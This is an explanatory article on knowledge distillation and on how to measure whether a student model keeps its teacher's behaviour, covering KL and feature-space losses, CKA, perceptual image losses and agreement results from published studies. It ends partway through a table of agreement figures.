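# Knowledge distillation with an added constraint, and how faithfully the student keeps the teacher's behaviour

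## What is distillation, and what does it mean to keep a teacher's behaviour?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Its best-known use is to make models smaller, by training a small model to imitate a large one that takes more computation to run. The teacher is normally frozen, meaning that its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Training adjusts the student's parameters until its outputs on a large set of inputs come close to the teacher's.

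Distillation is also used, less familiarly, to change one property of a model while keeping the rest of its behaviour. For example, a developer may want a model to put a hidden watermark in its images, resist manipulated inputs, run in simpler arithmetic, or do a new task. The developer can use the existing model as the teacher and train a student to have the new property and otherwise give the teacher's answers. How closely the student matches its teacher has to be tested, and the obvious ways of measuring it are misleading.

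### Scores, probabilities and temperature

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, fox and dog. For each photograph it computes three raw scores, the logits, one per class. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the values are positive and sum to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name, first divide every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$:

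$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for one photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for fox and 0 for dog. At temperature 1, the ordinary setting, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking is the same, but the two wrong answers together now have almost half of the probability, up from 13%.

The teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers hold information that a label lacks. The label "cat" doesn't show that this particular cat looks more like a fox than a dog, but the teacher's probabilities do. Similarly, Hinton and colleagues note that a good classifier will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. When the teacher is confident, these differences are between tiny probabilities. For example, it might give one handwritten 2 a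 probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These probabilities have almost no influence on training at temperature 1, but raising the temperature increases their influence.

To compare two sets of probabilities, distillation normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher's distribution $p$ and a student's distribution $q$ it is

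$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the teacher's and student's distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It weights each term by the teacher's probability, so the student's penalty is largest when it assigns too little probability to outputs the teacher rates as likely. Swapping the teacher and student generally changes the value.

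Now take two students that both answer "cat". The first is hesitant, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The second is exactly as confident in "cat" as the teacher but has fox and dog the wrong way round. For the hesitant student the divergence at temperature 1 is

$$0.867 \log\frac{0.867}{0.665} + 0.117 \log\frac{0.117}{0.245} + 0.016 \log\frac{0.016}{0.090} \approx 0.116$$

| Model | Logits | Cat | Fox | Dog | KL from teacher, $T=1$ | KL from teacher, $T=4$, times 16 |
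|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Hesitant student | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.306 |
| Swapped student | 4, 0, 2 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.203 | 0.967 |

The factor of 16 in the last column is $T^2$, and it belongs to the loss.

### The distillation loss, term by term

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. The loss of Hinton and colleagues adds two of them, one for the teacher and one for the true labels:

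$$L = T^2 \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\big) \; + \; \beta \, \big(-\log q^{(1)}_{y}\big)$$

In the first term, the teacher and student use the same raised temperature $T$. The 2015 paper writes this term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so it trains the student in the same way. The second term is the usual classification loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class $y$ at temperature 1. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the labels count. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the labels than on the teacher. They used a relative weight of 0.5 in their speech-recognition experiments.

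With that weight and a temperature of 4, the hesitant student in the table has a lower full loss than the swapped student, 0.51 against 1.04, because it has the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers and the swapped student does not. The swapped student has the lower loss on the label alone, 0.143 against 0.408, because it is more confident in the right answer.

The $T^2$ factor keeps the balance between the loss terms roughly the same when the temperature changes. Training follows the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. For the unscaled teacher term, the gradient on logit $i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. Raising the temperature shrinks this gradient because it increases the divisor $T$ and also brings the softened probabilities closer together. For the hesitant student's cat logit, the gradient falls in size from 0.20 at temperature 1 to 0.022 at temperature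 4. Multiplying by $T^2 = 16$ raises it to 0.35, the same order of magnitude as at temperature 1.

At very high temperatures, the teacher term becomes the squared difference between the teacher's logits and the student's, once each set is shifted to average zero. Every class then counts equally, however improbable. This can be a drawback because ordinary training hardly constrains the very negative logits, so they may be mostly noise. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more units in each of their two hidden layers. For students with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a student too small to copy everything does better when it ignores some of the very negative logits.

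### From compression to preservation

Before distillation had its name, Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small, fast models to replace large ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are combined), "usually without significant loss in performance". They trained the small models to match the ensemble's logits, which is the high-temperature case just described.

The 2015 experiments had the same aim. On the MNIST test digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, at a temperature of 20. In a second run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, after they raised one number, its bias towards answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks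 like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. For speech recognition, they distilled ten networks into one. The ten together classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 60.8% for the distilled network and 58.9% for a single network with ordinary training.

In all of these cases the developer wants a good small model, and the teacher is a means to that end. If the student departs from the teacher and is right, the developer is better off.

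Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, put the same loss to a different use. They wanted to teach an image classifier a new task when the data for its old task were no longer available. Ordinary further training, or fine-tuning, damages the old skill, because the layers that both tasks share drift to suit the new one. Their remedy has four steps:

1. Run the original network on the new task's images and record its old-task answers, however odd they are. (A network that knows scenes, shown a bird, still gives probabilities for kitchens and beaches.)
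2. Add output units for the new classes.
3. Train only those units, with everything else frozen.
4. Train the whole network on the sum of two losses: the ordinary loss on the new labels, and a distillation loss, at temperature 2, between the network's current old-task answers and the recorded ones.

Here the teacher is an earlier version of the student. The student starts with the teacher's behaviour, and the distillation loss is meant to preserve that behaviour against changes caused by the other loss.

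In one of their harder tests, Li and Hoiem took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and taught it to identify bird species. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Scenes (old task) | Birds (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 51.7 | – |
| Shared layers frozen, new layers added on top | 51.7 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 47.9 | 34.8 |
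| Training on both tasks' data | 50.2 | 36.3 |

Fine-tuning lowered the score on the old task by 8.4 points. The distillation loss cut that drop to 3.8 points but lowered the score on birds by one point. Access to the old data would have cut the drop to 1.5 points. The gap exists because photographs of birds are a poor sample of the inputs on which the scene classifier's behaviour matters. A preservation loss preserves the student's behaviour only on the training inputs and on inputs similar enough for the effect to carry over. When Li and Hoiem taught handwritten digits to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the score on the old task fell by 7.3 points even with the distillation loss, compared with only 2.3 points when they taught the same network birds.

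They also tried penalising changes in the shared parameters instead of changes in the outputs, which gave a worse trade-off between the two tasks. They attribute this to the fact that many small changes in parameters can add up to a large change in outputs. The exact formula for comparing outputs made little difference.

### The general objective

Take away the birds and the scenes and a general recipe is left:

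$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{property}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{preservation}}$$

The property loss is small when the student has the property the developer wants to add. The preservation loss is small when the student's outputs are close to the teacher's, on average over some set of inputs. It can be the KL divergence above, or it can compare the two models' internal activations or a trained vision network's representations of their output images. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the two losses count relative to each other.

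What $\lambda$ does is easiest to see when the added property is simply a better fit to new data. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, study this case. Companies that update a model in service want the new version to be more accurate, but they also want few of its answers to change, since every change can upset some other system and may need a person to check which version was right. The natural way to write this down is as a cap: make the error as small as possible, provided that the average divergence from the old model stays below a limit $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that the best classifier under such a cap is a blend,

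$$h^*(x) = a\,p(x) + (1-a)\,g(x)$$

where $g$ is the old model, $p$ the true class probabilities, and $a$ a number between 0 and 1. Distillation from the old model has the same solution. If both terms use temperature 1 and the student is free to output any probabilities at all, minimising the total loss gives exactly this blend with $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$. A weight of 3, for instance, leaves the student three quarters old model and one quarter new evidence.

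*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reading in Bayesian terms, with the teacher's predictions as a prior belief and the labels as evidence. The weight $\lambda$ measures the strength of the prior. In the paper's formula, it has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ extra labels to each example, divided among the classes in proportion to the teacher's predicted probabilities.

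In theory, then, choosing a weight is equivalent to choosing a cap. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee for real training data assumes that a mixture of two allowed models is also an allowed model, which is not true of neural networks with a fixed architecture. In practice, they train with several weights and keep the most accurate model that stays within the cap. Their cap also limits divergence rather than the number of changed answers, which is closer to what a user notices. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) counts changed answers and treats "negative flips", inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, as the most disruptive.

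A property added through a loss term is a soft constraint. Training can trade it off against preserving the teacher's behaviour, and usually neither loss reaches zero. For example, a student trained to watermark its images may produce marks that a detector sometimes misses and also change the images slightly but visibly. A developer who uses a soft constraint therefore needs to measure both how well the student learned the property and how much of the teacher's behaviour it kept.

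Other properties are hard constraints, which the student's architecture or number format guarantees regardless of training. If the student stores each parameter in 4 bits, for example, every parameter takes one of 16 values whatever the value of $\lambda$. The objective then needs no property loss, and training minimizes the preservation loss among students that meet the constraint. Because the property is fixed, any conflict between it and the teacher's behaviour makes the student less like the teacher.

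Preservation can also be absolute. In Li and Hoiem's experiment, freezing the shared layers left the scene classifier unchanged, but the bird classifier did more than 12 points worse than with their own method.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguish accuracy from fidelity, which the literature on distillation had often conflated. Accuracy is how often the student is right. Fidelity is how closely its outputs match the teacher's on inputs that neither model was trained on, whether or not the teacher is right. A faithful student repeats its teacher's mistakes, so a student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it on some inputs.

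They measure fidelity in two ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of test inputs on which teacher and student have the same first choice:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_k(x_i) = \arg\max_k q_k(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two choices coincide and 0 if they do not. Average KL is the mean over the same inputs of the KL divergence from teacher to student. Agreement is easy to interpret and blind to everything below the first choice: the hesitant student and the swapped student both score a perfect 1 on the cat photograph. Average KL picks up such differences, but a value of 0.1 has no obvious meaning for a user. Both measures carry over to language models, whose output at each step is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

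Accuracy is a poor substitute for either. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ disagree on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of inputs and at most $e_1 + e_2$ (or 100%, if the sum is larger). Two models that are each 90% accurate can therefore disagree on anywhere from none to a fifth of all inputs. For Li and Hoiem's scene classifier, whose accuracy went from 51.7% to 47.9%, the limits are 3.8% and 100%. The student kept most of its skill at the old task, but we can't tell from these figures how many of its individual answers it kept. Among language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between how closely students match their teacher and how well they perform.

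### Why raw agreement misleads

The same limits can also make one model look more faithful to a teacher than another does, even when neither has learned anything from it. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best model is right and the worst is wrong on at least 40% of inputs, so those two can agree on at most 60%. The 75% and 95% models are wrong on 25% and 5% of inputs, so both are right, and therefore agree, on at least 70%. The middle model will always look more faithful to the best one than the worst model does. Any change to training that makes a student more accurate is likely to raise its agreement with a good teacher in the same way.

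One response is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. As *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out, two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of inputs. At 50% accuracy, this falls to 25%. The two 90% models would also both be wrong on 1% of inputs, so their expected overlap is 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of inputs, their overlap is halfway between the expected 82% and 100%, and a chance-corrected score would be 0.5.

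This helps, but real errors are related. Some photographs are blurred, some labels are wrong, and most models trained on the same data make mistakes on the same inputs. A student can therefore share its teacher's errors without having learned them from the teacher.

Stanton and colleagues deal with this by distilling a control student, using the same procedure, from another teacher trained independently of the first. They then compare both students with the first teacher. If the real student agrees with that teacher on 85% of test inputs and the control student on 84%, nearly all of the agreement comes from general competence, and distillation passed on almost nothing specific to that teacher. If the control student agrees on only 70%, the other 15 points come from what the real student learned from that particular teacher.

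Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, use two other controls. One is a model that starts with the same parameters as the teacher but is trained only on the labels, with the data in a different order. The other is a student whose "teacher" gives every class the same probability, so distillation gives it nothing to learn. They claim transfer only when the real student is significantly closer to the teacher than both controls are, on most of their measures. They also measure agreement separately on inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong, because any competent model will agree with the teacher on most of the inputs it gets right but is less likely to repeat its particular mistakes by accident.

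Distillation usually makes a student more like its teacher than independent training would. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) compared distilled students with students of the same kind trained independently, and found that the distilled students' boundaries between classes were almost always closer to the teacher's.

These controls suit a student that starts from scratch. A student that starts as a copy of its teacher agrees with it on everything before training begins, and even careless training may preserve most of that agreement. For such a student, the more informative comparison is the same training with $\lambda$ set to zero, which corresponds to the fine-tuning baseline in Li and Hoiem's table. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the preservation loss.

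## What do feature-space and perceptual losses compare?

The KL divergence compares two models' outputs, not how they compute them. Each layer of a neural network takes in the previous layer's numbers and produces new ones, called its activations. Two networks can have quite different activations and still produce the same outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Multiplying one layer's activations $X$ by an invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights $W$ by its inverse, leaves the next layer's result unchanged, because $(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$.

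A feature-space loss compares the teacher's activations with the student's. It is useful when a student is hard to train from final answers alone, or when the activations are the output that matters. An image encoder, for example, turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other systems take as input. Image generators output pictures rather than probabilities, so the preservation loss needs a way to measure how different two pictures are.

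Each of these losses is zero, or close to it, for some differences between the student and the teacher. When a student has to gain an added property, training can introduce those differences with little or no increase in the loss. The choice of loss therefore determines which parts of the teacher's behaviour are protected.

### Matching a hidden layer

The simplest feature-space loss is the squared distance $\|a-b\|^2$ between the teacher's activations $a$ and the student's activations $b$. It constrains every activation at that layer, at least on the training inputs, but it requires both layers to have the same number of units. It also penalises harmless differences, such as the one introduced by the matrix $A$ above.

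Cosine similarity is looser:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a classifier's logits are a matrix times its last hidden layer. Doubling that layer's activations keeps their cosine similarity to the original at 1 but doubles the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, fox and dog become 8, 4 and 0, and the probability of "cat" rises from 0.87 to 0.98.

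Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, dealt with layers of different sizes. They wanted students that were deeper than the teacher but thinner, with fewer units per layer, and such networks are hard to train. They chose a middle layer of the teacher, with activations $u(x)$, as a "hint" for a middle layer of the student, with activations $v(x)$. A small extra network $r$, the regressor, converts the student's activations to the size of the teacher's:

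$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u(x) - r(v(x))\|^2$$

Training has two stages. The first adjusts the regressor and the student's layers up to the middle one to minimize the hint loss. The second drops the regressor and trains the whole student with the ordinary distillation loss.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.61% accuracy, while its teacher, with about 9 million, reached 90.18%. When Romero and colleagues used the class labels instead of the hint in the first stage, the student failed to learn in the second. The hint therefore helped get training to work, but it didn't make the student a copy of the teacher. Given the gap in accuracy, the two must disagree on at least 1.43% of the test images.

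The hint loss does not penalize differences between the student's and teacher's activations that the regressor can undo. A linear regressor can undo any rotation, stretching or mixing of the student's units that loses no information. The student's activations can also contain extra information that the regressor discards. The second stage has no hint loss, so the student's middle layer can then drift away from the teacher's.

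### Matching where the activations are strong

In a convolutional network, the standard kind for images when these methods appeared, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to some kind of pattern, and each position in the grid corresponds to a region of the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, collapse the stack into a single map by adding up the squared activations at each position:

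$$Q_{hw} = \sum_c A_{chw}^2, \qquad L_{\text{AT}} = \left\| \frac{Q_S}{\|Q_S\|} - \frac{Q_T}{\|Q_T\|} \right\|$$

Here $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ are the student's and teacher's maps, written as vectors. In a face-recognition network, the maps from the middle layers are strongest around the eyes, nose and lips, while those from the top layers cover the whole face.

This method, attention transfer, does not compare the overall strength of the activations or, more importantly, which channels are active. If two channels at some position have the values 3 and 0 in the teacher and 0 and −3 in the student, both maps have a 9 there. The student could therefore respond to a quite different pattern in the same place without increasing the loss.

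Even so, attention transfer, the looser loss, produced students with lower error than matching full activations did in all four CIFAR-10 teacher-student pairings that Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried. In one pairing, a small student trained only on labels had an error rate of 8.77%. Matching full activations brought this to 8.62%, ordinary distillation to 8.39%, attention transfer to 8.25%, and attention transfer combined with ordinary distillation to 8.01%. But with a different teacher, ordinary distillation brought the same student's error to 7.41%, compared with 7.93% for attention transfer.

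### Matching the similarities between inputs

A different approach is to compare how each network relates its inputs to one another. Tung and Mori (2019), in *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, run a batch of $b$ images through both networks. For each network they put the activations into a matrix $Q$ with one row per image and compute $QQ^\top$, whose entries are the dot products between every pair of images. After dividing each row by its length they have a table $G$ for each network, and the loss is the average squared difference between the tables:

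$$L_{\text{SP}} = \frac{1}{b^2}\,\|G_T - G_S\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. The tables are $b$ by $b$ however many units the layers have, so the method needs no regressor. Rotating all of the student's activations together, or multiplying them all by the same number, changes nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a whole family of such losses, which compare similarities between images, between channels or between classes.

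In all five of Tung and Mori's CIFAR-10 pairings, students trained this way had error rates 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points lower than students trained by ordinary distillation. These students were matched to their teachers only at the last convolutional layer. Matching earlier layers as well did not improve the results further.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between inputs. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it to neural networks as a measuring instrument, and others have since used it as a loss, by penalising low scores. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the teacher's and student's activations for the same inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

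$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two networks' centred similarity tables, with each table treated as one long vector.

CKA ignores rotations and reflections of the activations, changes in their overall scale and, because it centres them, any constant offset. It does change if the activations are stretched along a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between any two full-rank representations with at least as many units as inputs. They also point out that the relative scale of different directions is consistent between separately trained networks, so it is probably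 meaningful.

CKA can also stay high when the student loses information that the teacher encodes in small variations, because the formula gives much more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Suppose a teacher's activations vary in two independent directions, ten times as widely in one as in the other. If the student loses the narrower direction entirely, CKA is still 0.99995.

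### The same activations under four losses

A teacher layer with two units might have activations of (2, 1) for a photograph of a cat, (0, −2) for a fox and (−2, 1) for a dog. One student doubles all these activations, a second rotates each pair by 90 degrees, a third doubles only the first unit's activation, and a fourth adds 3 to the first unit's activation.

| Student | Cat | Fox | Dog | Mean squared distance | Mean cosine | Similarity-preserving loss | CKA |
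|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | (4, 2) | (0, −4) | (−4, 2) | 4.67 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated | (−1, 2) | (2, 0) | (−1, −2) | 9.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched | (4, 1) | (0, −2) | (−4, 1) | 2.67 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Shifted | (5, 1) | (3, −2) | (1, 1) | 9.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1 |

For the stretched student, for instance, the unit averages are already zero and the formula gives

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16^2 + 6^2}{\sqrt{8^2+6^2}\,\sqrt{32^2+6^2}} = \frac{292}{325.6} \approx 0.90$$

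The rotated student matches the teacher perfectly under CKA but has a cosine similarity of zero with it. The stretched student is the closest of the four in squared distance, but it is the only one without a perfect CKA score. The shifted student matches the teacher under CKA but not under the similarity-preserving loss, because only CKA subtracts each feature's average. A linear regressor with a constant term could undo all four changes, so the FitNets hint loss could be zero for every student in the table.

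Which of these results is useful depends on what uses the activations next. A rotation does no harm if the student's later layers adapt to it. But if a search engine compares new embeddings with stored teacher embeddings, a rotated student's embeddings are useless, even with a perfect CKA score. If other systems will keep using the encoder, the loss needs to fix the direction of each embedding, and its length too if those systems use it.

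### Why pixel distance fails

For two images $\hat{y}$ and $y$ with $C$ colour channels, height $H$ and width $W$, the pixel loss is

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\|\hat{y}-y\|^2$$

Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, point out that an image and a copy shifted by one pixel look the same but can be far apart in pixel distance. An extreme case is a pattern of alternating black (0) and white (1) vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, so the loss is 1, the largest possible value. A plain grey rectangle, at 0.5 everywhere, has a loss of only 0.25, so it counts as a better copy than the shifted stripes.

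The same arithmetic makes pixel losses favour blur. If a model can't tell exactly where an edge should go, the average of the possible images has the lowest expected pixel loss, and that average is blurred. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) notes that blurring an image changes its look a lot but its pixel distance from the original only a little.

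### Perceptual losses

Johnson and colleagues compare the images inside a third network, which is neither the teacher nor the student. They use VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, and keep it frozen. If $\phi_j(y)$ is the network's activations at layer $j$ for image $y$, with $C_j$ channels on a grid of $H_j$ by $W_j$, their feature loss is

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\,\|\phi_j(\hat{y})-\phi_j(y)\|^2$$

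Searching for images that minimise a feature-space loss for a given target shows what the loss preserves. With an early layer of VGG, the images tended to be visually indistinguishable from the target. With later layers, they kept the content and overall layout but not the colours, textures or exact shapes. A developer who uses only a late layer therefore leaves the student free to change all three.

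They also use a style loss, which has nearly the opposite effect. For each image it records how strongly every pair of channels is active together, added up over all positions:

$$G_{cc'} = \frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\sum_{h,w}\phi_{hwc}\,\phi_{hwc'}$$

The loss is the squared difference between the two images' tables. Because each table is summed over positions, the loss preserves colours and textures but not where things are.

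Zhang and colleagues asked how well such distances agree with human judgement. They showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The metric they built from the answers is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw})\big\|^2$$

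Here $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ is the vector of channel activations at one position in layer $l$, scaled to unit length, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel. LPIPS extends the earlier loss by using several layers at once, scaling the activations, and applying the channel weights $w_l$, which are learned from the human answers. The VGG version has 1,472 of these weights. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) treats this version as a generalisation of Johnson and colleagues' loss.

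Averaged over six test sets, pixel distance matched the human choices 63.2% of the time. SSIM, a traditional measure based on the statistics of small patches, did no better, at 63.1%. Distances in three image classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before any learning from human answers. People were only 73.9% consistent, so the classifiers closed roughly half of the gap between pixel distance and people. Weights learned from the human answers added less than the classifiers' features did, between 0.3 and 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs.

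Because of the scaling, LPIPS compares only the pattern of activations at each position, not their overall strength. Differences in channels with small weights add little to the LPIPS distance, and details that don't affect the classifier's activations add nothing.

Czolbe, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model*, think that this last weakness is serious. A good classifier gives the same answer for a sharp and a slightly noisy photograph of a dog, so its features may discard just the details that make an image look real. Their alternative starts from an older model of human vision by Andrew Watson. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns of different frequencies, and divides each change by a visibility threshold $S$:

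$$D = \Big(\sum_{i,j,k}\left|\frac{C_{ijk}-C'_{ijk}}{S_{ijk}}\right|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $C_{ijk}$ is the strength of wave pattern $(i,j)$ in block $k$. The threshold is higher in bright blocks, and higher for patterns that are already strong, because both make changes harder to see. With the model's suggested settings, a pattern with a basic threshold of 1 and a strength of 10 has a threshold of $10^{0.7} \approx 5$. A change of 2 then counts as 0.4, compared with 2 if the pattern had been absent.

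Watson-DFT, the version that Czolbe and colleagues recommend, measures the strength of each wave separately from its position, so it penalizes small shifts less. They trained image generators with several losses and compared the results by eye. On handwritten digits, Watson-DFT gave natural-looking numerals, the VGG version of LPIPS gave unnatural ones, and a version built on a smaller classifier gave unrecognizable shapes. The test is small, but it shows that a perceptual loss such as LPIPS can fail badly on images unlike the photographs used to tune it.

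Watson-DFT penalizes changes less in bright or busy parts of an image, where people are least likely to notice them. Watson-VGG, a related loss that developers use when training generators to watermark their images, applies the same idea to VGG's features instead of wave patterns. It therefore also depends on which differences VGG's features capture, and the results for Watson-DFT don't necessarily apply to it.

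LPIPS and the Watson losses mostly measure low-level appearance. DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to measure similarity between whole images, including layout, pose and subject. It joins the embeddings of several large vision models, fine-tuned on human judgements about some 20,000 sets of three images. Its distance is one minus the cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the embedding. DreamSim is less suited to checking fine detail, and small deliberate changes to an image can make its results inaccurate.

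### Do feature losses make students more faithful?

The case for feature losses rests mostly on accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results above are all accuracies or error rates, which don't measure fidelity.

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured fidelity directly. They trained small language models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays and to match the output of one of the teacher's six blocks of layers, using squared distance. Control models trained without the teacher's signal differed from the teacher in their top prediction on 25.2% of characters. With a heavy weight on the feature loss, matching block 4 reduced this to 24.1%, and matching block 5, which is nearer the output, reduced it to 20.4%. The feature loss barely changed accuracy, which was 57.1% for the controls, 57.0% for students matching block 4 and 57.6% for those matching block 5. The extra agreement with the teacher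 was concentrated on characters that the teacher got wrong.

They did not directly compare feature matching with output matching. In their output-matching experiments on the same text, disagreement fell by 6.4 points for a student of the teacher's size and by 3.8 points for a smaller one. Matching block 5 reduced it by 4.8 points, which lies between the two, so there is no sign that feature matching gives a more faithful student than output matching. The models are tiny, and the feature-matching figures come from a single teacher.

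At a more realistic scale, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, added a CKA term to the KL divergence when distilling language models into 4-bit versions. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 68.5% to 72.3%, with smaller gains in science and coding. They don't report how often either student gave the same answer as the teacher. The student with the CKA term got its KL divergence below 0.04 after 4,350 training steps, compared with 4,500 without it. This is the closest they come to measuring fidelity, but it shows only that the student learned faster, not that it ended up closer to the teacher.

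Some of the benefit may be available without looking inside the teacher. In *Rethinking the Dark Knowledge and Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL divergence matches individual probabilities but doesn't explicitly preserve the relations between classes, so a small student can rank the classes differently from its teacher. To address this, they use cosine similarity to compare the two models' confidence in each class relative to the others. Their method outperformed existing methods that use only the teacher's outputs.

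## How closely does a student match its teacher when nothing stands in the way?

When a student with an added property fails to match its teacher, the property may be the cause, or distillation may have fallen short on its own. Plain distillation, where the student only has to match the teacher, gives the baseline. Stanton and colleagues measured it under conditions that favoured a close match. They left the true labels out of the loss, so their students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In many of their experiments, the student also had the same architecture as the teacher, which is called self-distillation. Such a student could in principle match the teacher exactly by reaching the same parameters.

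### Digits and photographs

Their easiest test used LeNet-5, a convolutional network with five layers. A teacher trained on only 200 handwritten digits classified 84% to 86% of the test digits correctly. The student had the same architecture but was trained on the teacher's answers for far more images, including 60,000 MNIST digits and up to 700,000 images from a larger collection of handwriting. With enough of these images, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of the test digits. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of them, so the student must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes.

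The results were very different on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher and student were both ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, and they agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues enlarged the training set with artificial images. With an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, agreement reached 86% under the best of many training recipes. Even 86% overstates what the student learned from that particular teacher, because control students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much.

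The gap also appears on a larger dataset, ImageNet, and on text from IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative (see table). Each student has the same architecture as a single network in its teacher.

| Task | Networks in teacher | Top-1 agreement | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 88.4% | 0.142 |
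| IMDB | 1 | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 3 | 89.8% | 0.064 |
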